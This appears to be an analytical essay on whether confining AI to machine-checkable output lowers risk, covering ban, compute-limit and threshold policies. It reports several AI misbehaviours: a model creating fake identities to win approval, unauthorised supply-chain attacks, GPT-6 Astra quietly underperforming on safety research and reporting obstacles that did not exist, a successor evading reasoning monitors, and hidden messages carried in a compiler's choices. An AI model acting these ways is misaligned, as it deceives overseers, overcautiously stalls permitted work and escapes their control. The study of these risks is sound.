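The objection's fourth premise is that the systems AI research produces need not be confined. A company could keep one AI behind a proof checker for years and use the kernels it writes to train another AI that talks to the public.

The premise also fits what companies do now. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, writes English as freely as code. According to the extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for both self-improvement and biological and chemical abilities. OpenAI gave it stronger safeguards than any earlier model, but did not restrict it to work that a machine can check.

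### Four outcomes

Confinement can affect a danger in four ways.

- It removes the danger if the harm can no longer happen through anything the AI does or helps to build.
- It reduces the danger if the harm becomes less likely or less severe.
- It delays the danger if the harm is just as likely in the end but comes later.
- It moves the danger if the confined AI cannot cause the harm but a system built with its help can.

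The answer also depends on what the confined AI is compared with. It may be safer than an unconfined AI and still more dangerous than having no such AI.

### Four dangers

An AI that can communicate with people may deceive them. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that in a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, although nobody had told it to. Confinement removes the opportunity to deceive people if only a proof checker reads the output, and reduces it if engineers do. Much of the danger then moves to an unconfined successor, which could talk to anyone.

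A rule against English also stops an AI from talking somebody through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, but the AI could still write a program that designs molecules. Fist and Khan note in the introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that AI can already design viruses not found in nature. A rule that allows any task that can be scored automatically would have to exclude biology separately, while a rule that allows only pure mathematics already excludes it.

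An AI confined to code could still write cyberattacks, because an attack is a program and a computer can check whether it works. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulations. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. A confined AI without network access could not carry out an attack, but people could run what it wrote. Requiring a proof that each program meets its specification would not help much, because the specification could be to break into a computer. The same skills help defenders find and repair security holes, so it is unclear whether such an AI would make cyberattacks more dangerous.

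The fourth danger is a more capable successor that nobody confines. Suppose that people without AI would need 24 months to build it. In the earlier illustration, an unconfined AI doubled the pace of research, while an AI behind an automatic scorer might raise it 1.5 times and one behind a proof checker 1.2 times. The successor would then arrive after

24 / 2 = 12 months, 24 / 1.5 = 16 months, or 24 / 1.2 = 20 months.

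With the confined AI, the successor arrives four to eight months later than it would with an unconfined AI and four to eight months earlier than it would with no AI.

| Danger | Unconfined AI | AI confined to code | No such AI | Effect of confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of people | Can write to anyone | Can mislead only people who read its code | None from this source | Reduced, partly moved to the successor |
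| Help with biological weapons | Can give advice and design molecules | Can write design programs unless the rule excludes biology | None from this source | Reduced, partly moved to the successor |
| Cyberattack | Can write attacks and carry them out | Can write attacks for people to run | No attacks or repairs from this source | Slightly reduced |
| Unconfined successor | 12 months | 16 to 20 months | 24 months | Delayed |

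How much confinement lowers the total risk depends on how dangerous the successor is. Let d be the chance that the AI itself causes a catastrophe over some period, and s the chance that its successor does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − d)(1 − s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unconfined AI has a direct danger d of 10% and a danger from its successor s of 20%, giving a total of 28%. If confinement lowers d to 2% and s to 18%, the total falls to 19.6%, a drop of less than a third, even though the direct danger has fallen by four fifths. If the successor were much safer, so that confinement lowered d by the same amount and s from 1% to 0.9%, the total would fall from 10.9% to 2.9%.

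People who fear the next generation of AI more than the current one will therefore see less value in confinement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of them. The introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports his view that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%.

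### Too little time to test

Faster research can be dangerous even if every output of the confined AI is correct. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers, officials and forecasters discussed the automation of AI research. The participants worried mainly that people would understand and control less of the research, and that they would have less time to respond to new abilities.

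Proof checking partly addresses the worry about control, but it covers only the kernel, not the model trained with it. People still need time to study that model. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that faster research could lead sooner to abilities useful for cyber or biological attacks. Faster research could also outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

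Suppose that safety testing takes six months and a new generation of models arrives every twelve. Developers then have six months of slack, which they can use to repair faults or repeat a doubtful test. If research goes twice as fast, a new generation arrives every six months and the slack is gone. In general,

slack = T / v − t / u,

where T is the original time between generations, v the speed-up of research, t the original testing time and u the speed-up of testing. If testing does not speed up, a confined AI that makes research 1.5 times as fast leaves two months of slack, and one that makes it 1.2 times as fast leaves four.

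If the tests speed up equally, the slack still shrinks. With v and u both equal to 2, developers have 6 − 3 = 3 months, half of what they had before. That may be enough for engineers whose own work has also become faster, but faster AI research doesn't make parliaments pass laws faster. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, as saying that "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously" in the period when the most extreme risks emerge. Toner and colleagues add that faster progress could widen the gap between the models inside companies and those the public can examine, which would make it harder for outsiders to help.

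The example assumes that faster research means more frequent generations. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic was in capability scores, so a company might instead keep its old timetable and make each model a larger advance on the last. Testers would then have more to find out in the same amount of time. Testing may also be getting slower. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports OpenAI's view that a model's capabilities are becoming harder to determine.

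### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Faster progress would be less worrying if AI helped safety research at least as much as it helped capabilities research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can give alignment research the same kind of help they already give to developing their successors.

Safety goals are harder to score. A timer can measure whether a kernel is faster, but no similar instrument measures whether a model would be honest when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is checking. An honesty benchmark covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

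AI may also do safety work worse than equally difficult work of other kinds. OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 that this had happened with GPT-6 Astra. According to extracts in thezvi, researchers noticed that on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

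OpenAI then tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, the two programs in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. A hidden rubric listed what a complete job should contain. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

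Open refusals explain little of this gap. When OpenAI excluded them, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 5. It shrank to 4.7 when OpenAI also excluded runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI excluded every run in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

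OpenAI found no evidence that Astra underperformed in order to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it cannot exclude motives that Astra did not write down. Much safety research involves things that look dangerous, such as training a model to evade a monitor. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests that these tasks resemble what models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to prompt an open refusal. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, objects that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help.

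The problem was rarer in employees' everyday use. Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the true rate may be higher, because these figures count only the decisions Astra put into words.

Confinement to code would not prevent this, since the test consisted of coding tasks. A complete specification would help, because a checker rejects a program that lacks a required part, but researchers can rarely write such a specification for an open-ended safety question. They could also try removing the comments and renaming the variables before the AI sees the code. Astra's two versions differed only in such wording, so this might close the gap, but it would also remove information the AI sometimes needs.

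There is also good evidence that AI can help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark not used in the search, to audits of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

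In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues say alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, extra AI labour might speed up alignment research more than it speeds up research that has to wait for large training runs.

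Both projects worked on problems that the researchers could measure. The paper on the ten failures claims success only for "well-characterized" failures, though its blog version has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning. This matters because training on code can sometimes make a model misbehave elsewhere.

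A confined AI would probably contribute less to this kind of safety work than the agents did. They proposed training data as well as methods, and examples that teach a model not to flatter people are likely to be conversations, which a rule allowing only code would forbid. Suppose that such a rule lets the AI do half of capabilities research but only a quarter of safety testing, in both cases ten times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research becomes 1.82 times as fast and safety testing 1.29 times. The slack in the earlier example then falls from six months to

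12 / 1.82 − 6 / 1.29 = 1.9 months.

These shares are invented, and a rule that exempted safety data would give a better result. But if the AI's owners can use it for kernels but not for honesty training, confinement itself shifts the balance of research towards capabilities.

### People still decide what to train

Defenders of confinement can answer the fourth premise that people choose what to do with a confined AI's programs. A faster kernel does not start a training run, and the AI's owners may decide to confine its successor as well, or not to build one.

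In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron or programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor without people. The essay accepts METR's result as good evidence of weak recursion. The result is hardly evidence of strong recursion, though, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people probably wrote most of the specifications. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, likewise found that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. An AI that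 can only return programs for the tasks it receives is even further from doing either.

Companies have also stopped their own projects. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and restarted a large run on 28 August 2026. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or describe its work accurately enough to users.

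These decisions show that premise 4 need not hold, but not that companies will confine what they build. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after cancelling its predecessor, though the newer model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, asking for help in building the means to slow frontier AI development as a whole. It describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Toner and colleagues expect the same pressure to make companies automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

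Human control also depends on good information. If an AI quietly does less than it could on safety research, the people in charge may approve a successor because a test for the successor's worst faults was never finished.

### Others would build the successor anyway

Another reply, which answers the third premise, is that an unconfined successor will arrive whether or not a particular company uses a confined AI. The confined AI may speed up that company's research without speeding up progress in the world as a whole.

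The first unconfined successor appears at

min(t_owner, t_others),

the earlier of the dates at which the confined AI's owner and everybody else could build one. Suppose the owner would need 24 months without the AI and 16 months with it. If others need only 14 months, the confined AI does not change the date. If others need 20, it brings the successor forward by four months. The reply therefore works for a company that is behind but not for one that uses a confined AI to take or extend the lead.

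Followers are close behind, at least in some fields. AISI found that, on cybersecurity tasks, two recent open models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A leading company that abstained might therefore delay a dangerous ability by less than a year. But followers can learn from the leader's products and publications, so if the leader slows down, they may slow down too. In that case t_others is not fixed, and followers would take longer to reach the same point alone than the gap suggests.

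The reply also weakens the case for confinement, because confining one company's AI would protect people only from that company's AI. If other companies will build unconfined AI anyway, the public will still be exposed to models that can manipulate people and help make biological weapons.

Defenders could argue instead that a lead is useful because whoever holds it can use the time for safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues make this argument about countries in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, saying that a longer American lead over China would give more time to manage risks. In the example with rivals 20 months away, a company that could build the successor in 16 months with the confined AI has four months for extra testing before it loses first place. Without the confined AI, it would finish four months behind. This is an advantage if the company uses the time for testing,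 but competition gives it a reason to start on the next model instead.

### Safer than the realistic alternative

Defenders can also accept all four premises and still prefer confinement. They then dispute the conclusion, or at least the practical lesson that people draw from it. No leading AI company proposes to do its research without AI, so the realistic alternative is an unconfined model. Compared with such a model, a confined one poses less risk of manipulation and of help with biological weapons, poses no more risk of cyberattack, and delays the successor. People can prefer confinement on these grounds without agreeing on how dangerous the successor will be, because restricting an AI cannot make it speed up research more.

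Doing without AI would have drawbacks too. The Hyperdimensional essay points out that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on AI to watch other AI systems, improve security and study how models work, though some of this research also makes models more capable. Fist and Khan warn that slower progress could delay large benefits, such as new cures.

Christiano disputes what counts as realistic. He thinks people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when it matters most. If a slowdown is achievable, the confined AI should be compared with a world that has less AI research, and the successor would arrive sooner with the confined AI than in that world.

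Even when a confined AI is compared with an unconfined one, the ranking assumes that people use both in the same way from the same date. The confined AI's reputation for safety could make that assumption false. Suppose that a government allows a confined AI into research at once but would have barred an unconfined one for a year. With the confined AI, the unconfined successor arrives after 24 / 1.5 = 16 months. With the unconfined AI, people do the first 12 months of work at the old pace and the remaining 12 months' worth in six with the AI's help, so the successor arrives after 18 months, two months later than with the confined AI.

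## Rules that would also keep a confined AI out of AI research

If a confined AI can still speed up the building of unconfined ones, the obvious fix is to forbid that use too. A government or company could ban AI development as a subject, accept only proofs from the AI, ration the chips for experiments, require a proof before an AI changes itself, or require precautions once AI passes a set level of ability. These rules weaken different premises of the objection, and some would prevent much more useful work than others.

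### A ban on the subject

A ban on AI development is easy to apply to a recipe for training language models, which has no other use, but much harder to apply to software that AI companies use along with everyone else.

A rule that let a confined AI write only high-precision matrix multiplication kernels would keep it from writing the low-precision kernels used in language model training, but it could also block kernels for some of the best weather forecasts. Traditional forecasts simulate the atmosphere with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while companies do most of the arithmetic in language model training with 16 bits or fewer. But some of the best forecasts now come from neural networks, which can use the same low-precision arithmetic as language models. Allowing kernels for those forecasts would let AI companies have them too.

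A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a chip. XLA and Triton are compilers made for machine learning, so a ban would clearly cover them. Both use LLVM for part of this translation. LLVM is general-purpose compiler software that programmers also use to build browsers and phone apps, so an AI that improves it may improve AI training without working on anything labelled as AI.

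With a statistical optimiser, which finds the parameters that best fit some data, size offers a possible dividing line. Newton's method uses a table of n² numbers to fit n parameters. A medical model with 1,000 parameters needs a million entries, but a language model with a billion parameters would need 10¹⁸, far more than an AI cluster can hold in memory. A rule could safely permit work on Newton's method in this form. Gradient descent, whose basic step is

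θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

only has to store about n numbers. Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss and η is the size of the step. The same line of code fits 20 parameters or 20 billion, so an improvement made for a hospital could also help to train a language model.

The last hard case is a scheduler for data centres. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it works the same way whatever the jobs are for. A ban could cover this case only by regulating how Google uses the recovered capacity.

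A ban based on a request's stated purpose is easy to evade, since a customer can ask for a weather kernel and use it to train a chatbot. Reading the code would often not reveal the real purpose. In OpenAI's paired tests of GPT-6 Astra, changing names, comments and documentation was enough to make the same program look like safety research or capabilities research. A ban based on effect would catch such cases, but it would also cover nearly everything that makes computers faster.

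A leaky ban could still do a lot of good. Suppose that dual-use code lets an AI company finish its experiments in 80% of the time, while people do all the other research. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the earlier production function gives

1 / (0.5/1.25 + 0.5/1) = 1.11,

an increase of 11%. Output was 2.2 when AI also supplied ten times the labour. The ban attacks the second premise, that a confined AI can do much of machine learning research, and it does so fairly well even if kernels and compilers get through.

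One drawback of a full ban is that it would stop AI agents from doing the alignment research described earlier. An exemption for safety work would require someone to tell it apart from capabilities work, which could be hard because the two can consist of the same code.

At least one developer, Anthropic, had limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research by mid-2026, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could not use it in their experiment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have also long forbidden customers to use model output to build competing models. These restrictions apply only to outsiders. Anthropic's own staff used its most capable models for research throughout the year that METR studied, so the restrictions did not keep AI out of AI research at Anthropic itself, where it probably mattered most.

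### Only proofs of statements that people pose

A stricter rule would let people state a theorem and let the AI return only a proof. This is close to the provability oracle, except that people may read the proof. The rule would exclude training recipes, reward models and almost every other result that researchers have to measure.

People can still obtain programs and designs from such an AI by asking whether one exists. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve later found a method that needs only 48, for matrices of complex numbers. A person could have posed this as a theorem:

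there is a method that multiplies any two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications.

The natural proof is the method itself, written out so that a checker can confirm the algebra. This method does little for AI chips, which are built for the textbook calculation. But an engineer could likewise ask for a proof that some circuit with at most 5,000 gates matches an existing one. Any proof the AI found would normally contain the new circuit.

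Even an oracle that releases one bit per theorem could leak a program if its owners chose each theorem after seeing the previous answer. They could ask whether a correct kernel exists whose code begins with 0, then ask about the next bit, and so on. A 10-kilobyte kernel has 80,000 bits, so they would need about 80,000 questions. Limiting the number of questions would stop this, but it would also limit how much mathematics the oracle could settle.

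Most of the second premise would not hold under this rule. People would have to think of the experiments, write the theorems and interpret the results, and the earlier estimate for a proofs-only rule was a speed-up of 1.2 or lower. The AI would still be useful for mathematics, secure software and verified hardware. But the loss would be very large, because the AI could not suggest which theorems matter, design a drug, or show by measurement that one program runs faster than another. Companies that sell AI for office work would lose almost their entire product.

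### Fewer experiments

A government could limit research compute instead of the AI's output. The AI could then write thousands of experiments, but its owners could run only a few. This would weaken the third premise, that doing the research faster makes AI progress materially faster.

How well it works depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between compute and labour, which nobody has measured reliably. The table gives research output when AI supplies ten times the labour, with compute and labour weighted equally and output before AI set to 1.

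| Elasticity σ | Research compute unchanged | Research compute halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

If σ is 0.5, halving compute slightly more than cancels the tenfold gain in labour. If σ is 1, compute would have to be cut to a tenth of the old amount to cancel that gain. If σ is 2.58, the formula gives an output of 3.2 even with no compute. That can't be right for a field that depends on experiments, which suggests that such a high elasticity cannot hold under a tight compute limit.

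The limit would also wear away. At the rate of software progress that Tadepalli uses, half as many chips would do as much work as the original number after

ln(2) / 0.92 = 0.75 years,

or about nine months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold its effect constant. If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, better software helps less, because companies tend to spend the savings on larger models. In that case the limit would last longer and would hit hardest where Gundlach and colleagues think most of the important ideas prove themselves, in large runs.

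One safety measure already works as a small limit on compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring software that samples every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, where it adds roughly 20% overhead. If a job needs 1.2 times as much chip time, the same chips do about a sixth less research. OpenAI accepted this slowdown for security, which suggests that companies will give up some speed when they are frightened enough.

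Inspectors could enforce a compute limit by counting chips and hours, without reading the AI's output or guessing its purpose. Chips that run only approved programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would make the counting easier. But safety researchers need experiments too, and exempting them would bring back the problem of telling safety research from other AI research. A limit in one country would also do little about companies elsewhere.

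### Proof before every self-modification

Another rule would let an AI change itself only after proving that the change is acceptable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the purest version. It begins with a program for its ordinary task and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, along with a utility function that gives every outcome a score. The search looks for a new program p′ together with a proof that

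expected utility of switching to p′ now > expected utility of continuing to search.

The right side includes the chance of finding something better later, so the machine switches only when waiting is provably worse. It may then overwrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

The axioms must describe the world well enough to predict which program will do better in it, and nobody can write such axioms for an AI that talks to people. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb also implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This makes it hard for a machine to approve a successor just because the successor will also act only on proofs.

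A proposal from 2026 avoids both difficulties by choosing a much humbler program to improve. A compiler C is correct if

for every program p and input x, running C(p) on x gives the same output as running p on x.

A compiler written in the language it compiles can compile its own source code. Suppose C₀ is a compiler that has been proved correct. When it compiles the source code of a correct compiler, the proof guarantees that the result, C₁, behaves as that source code prescribes, so C₁ is also correct. The same argument covers C₂, C₃ and every later generation without a new proof. CakeML, a verified compiler, has already compiled itself in this way. The better-known CompCert cannot, because it is written in a different language from the one it compiles.

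The proposed compiler would also search many possible translations in parallel on many processors. A faster version could try more translations in the same time and so might produce an even faster one. This would be a loop of self-improvement, limited to one task and with a guarantee that holds throughout.

The guarantee does not rule out leaks of secret information, which matters for any confined AI. Suppose a company offers the compiler as a service to many customers, who want to keep their source code secret. If a program has eight equally correct translations, the compiler's choice among them can carry three bits of information, perhaps about another customer's program. A thousand such choices could carry 3,000 bits, and every translation would still satisfy the theorem. The time a program takes to answer can also leak secrets. The designers can prevent the first kind of leak by requiring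 the compiler to choose by a fixed rule that depends only on what the customer may know. To prevent timing leaks, they need a further theorem. An AI that writes proved programs can also choose among correct answers, so it can hide a message in its code even if the proof checker is sound.

No comparable theorem exists for a language model. A computer can confirm by arithmetic that new parameters give a lower loss on a fixed text, but it cannot prove that the new model is more useful or still honest, because nobody has defined either property exactly. A rule that demanded such a proof would therefore stop nearly all training of new models. If it applied to every developer, it would answer the objection by ending most AI research, including research people do without AI.

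A weaker rule looks more practical. It would require the developers to prove, before each change, that the surrounding software will still send every output through the checker. This theorem does not depend on the network's parameters, so the network could improve while the system stayed confined. The rule would make the fourth premise false for direct successors of the confined AI. However, the owners could still use the AI's kernels to train a separate model without a checker, and a verified compiler would make that training cheaper.

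### Thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies have chosen to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add precautions when their models reach them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability levels. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For self-improvement, High means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated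 AI research. One sign would be an AI scientist better than any human, and another would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for the pace of progress, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." The threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

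Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise had one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that could, at about the same cost, replace any of Google's teams working on better AI. Both levels called for stronger protection against theft and a safety review covering large-scale use inside the company as well as public release.

### What happened when models reached them

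In July 2026 OpenAI rated none of its three new models High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Just over four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level, largely on tests that a program can score. OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. According to extracts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the rating plainly but doubts these steps would be enough if it mattered most.

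OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the system card, describes the company's wider safeguards. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employees and again before it reaches customers. OpenAI introduced many of these measures after the attack on Hugging Face, so the High rating does not account for all of them.

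The safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra address criminals who misuse the model and models that act without permission. They do not address using the model to help train an ordinary successor. OpenAI also priced input and output tokens 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, so any customer who wants help with machine learning can now buy more for the same money. The High threshold thus brought more security around AI research without keeping AI out of it.

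At Anthropic, the dispute is about whether the company has reached its threshold. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that it had not. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer measure much improvement.

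After reviewing the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. The Boston 25 News article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The judgment was close, as METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one private indicator. Given the uncertainty in such measurements, that figure is indistinguishable from 2, so the difference is a poor reason to wait.

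By early November, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the full threshold. Cotra reads METR's later assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already met it. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy and on new security measures.

### Late, and marked by the companies themselves

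A threshold defined by the pace of progress is likely to trigger late. By the time METR measured the doubling at Anthropic, the company had already kept up the faster pace for about a year. Anthropic's definition partly allows for this, because the company may act on a doubling it expects. OpenAI's measure of pace for Critical does not. If research had to run five times as fast for three months to qualify, models would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the threshold. OpenAI would then depend on its other sign, an AI scientist better than people, for an earlier warning.

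Tests of ability can warn earlier, but they stop being informative once models score near the maximum. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's report of February 2026, found that most of the company's tests of autonomy were already saturated. Anthropic had therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their opinions were informative because they used the model every day, but they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

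The companies also control the decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment. This clause makes commercial sense, but it weakens the threshold when competition is most dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called an earlier version of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company could change it at any time.

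This problem remains even when a company acts in good faith, because the company can misjudge its own model. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough.'" They want government, universities and civil society to help set and oversee the safety thresholds, as happens in other industries that can cause irreversible harm. These outside overseers would need at least the access that METR had at Anthropic, and the company should have no right to redact their findings. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion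 that Congress subpoena METR's full report.

The current thresholds do not affect the first three premises. They do affect the fourth, because a company that reaches a threshold must put safeguards around what it builds, but those safeguards fall well short of confinement. The thresholds burden companies much less than a ban or a limit on chips would, which helps explain why companies adopted them voluntarily. A regulator could make a threshold much stronger by attaching a limit on research compute to it, so that reaching the threshold would slow the research itself. The limit would then place no burden on companies until AI had become good enough at AI research to make it necessary, provided that somebody outside the company could tell when that had happened.
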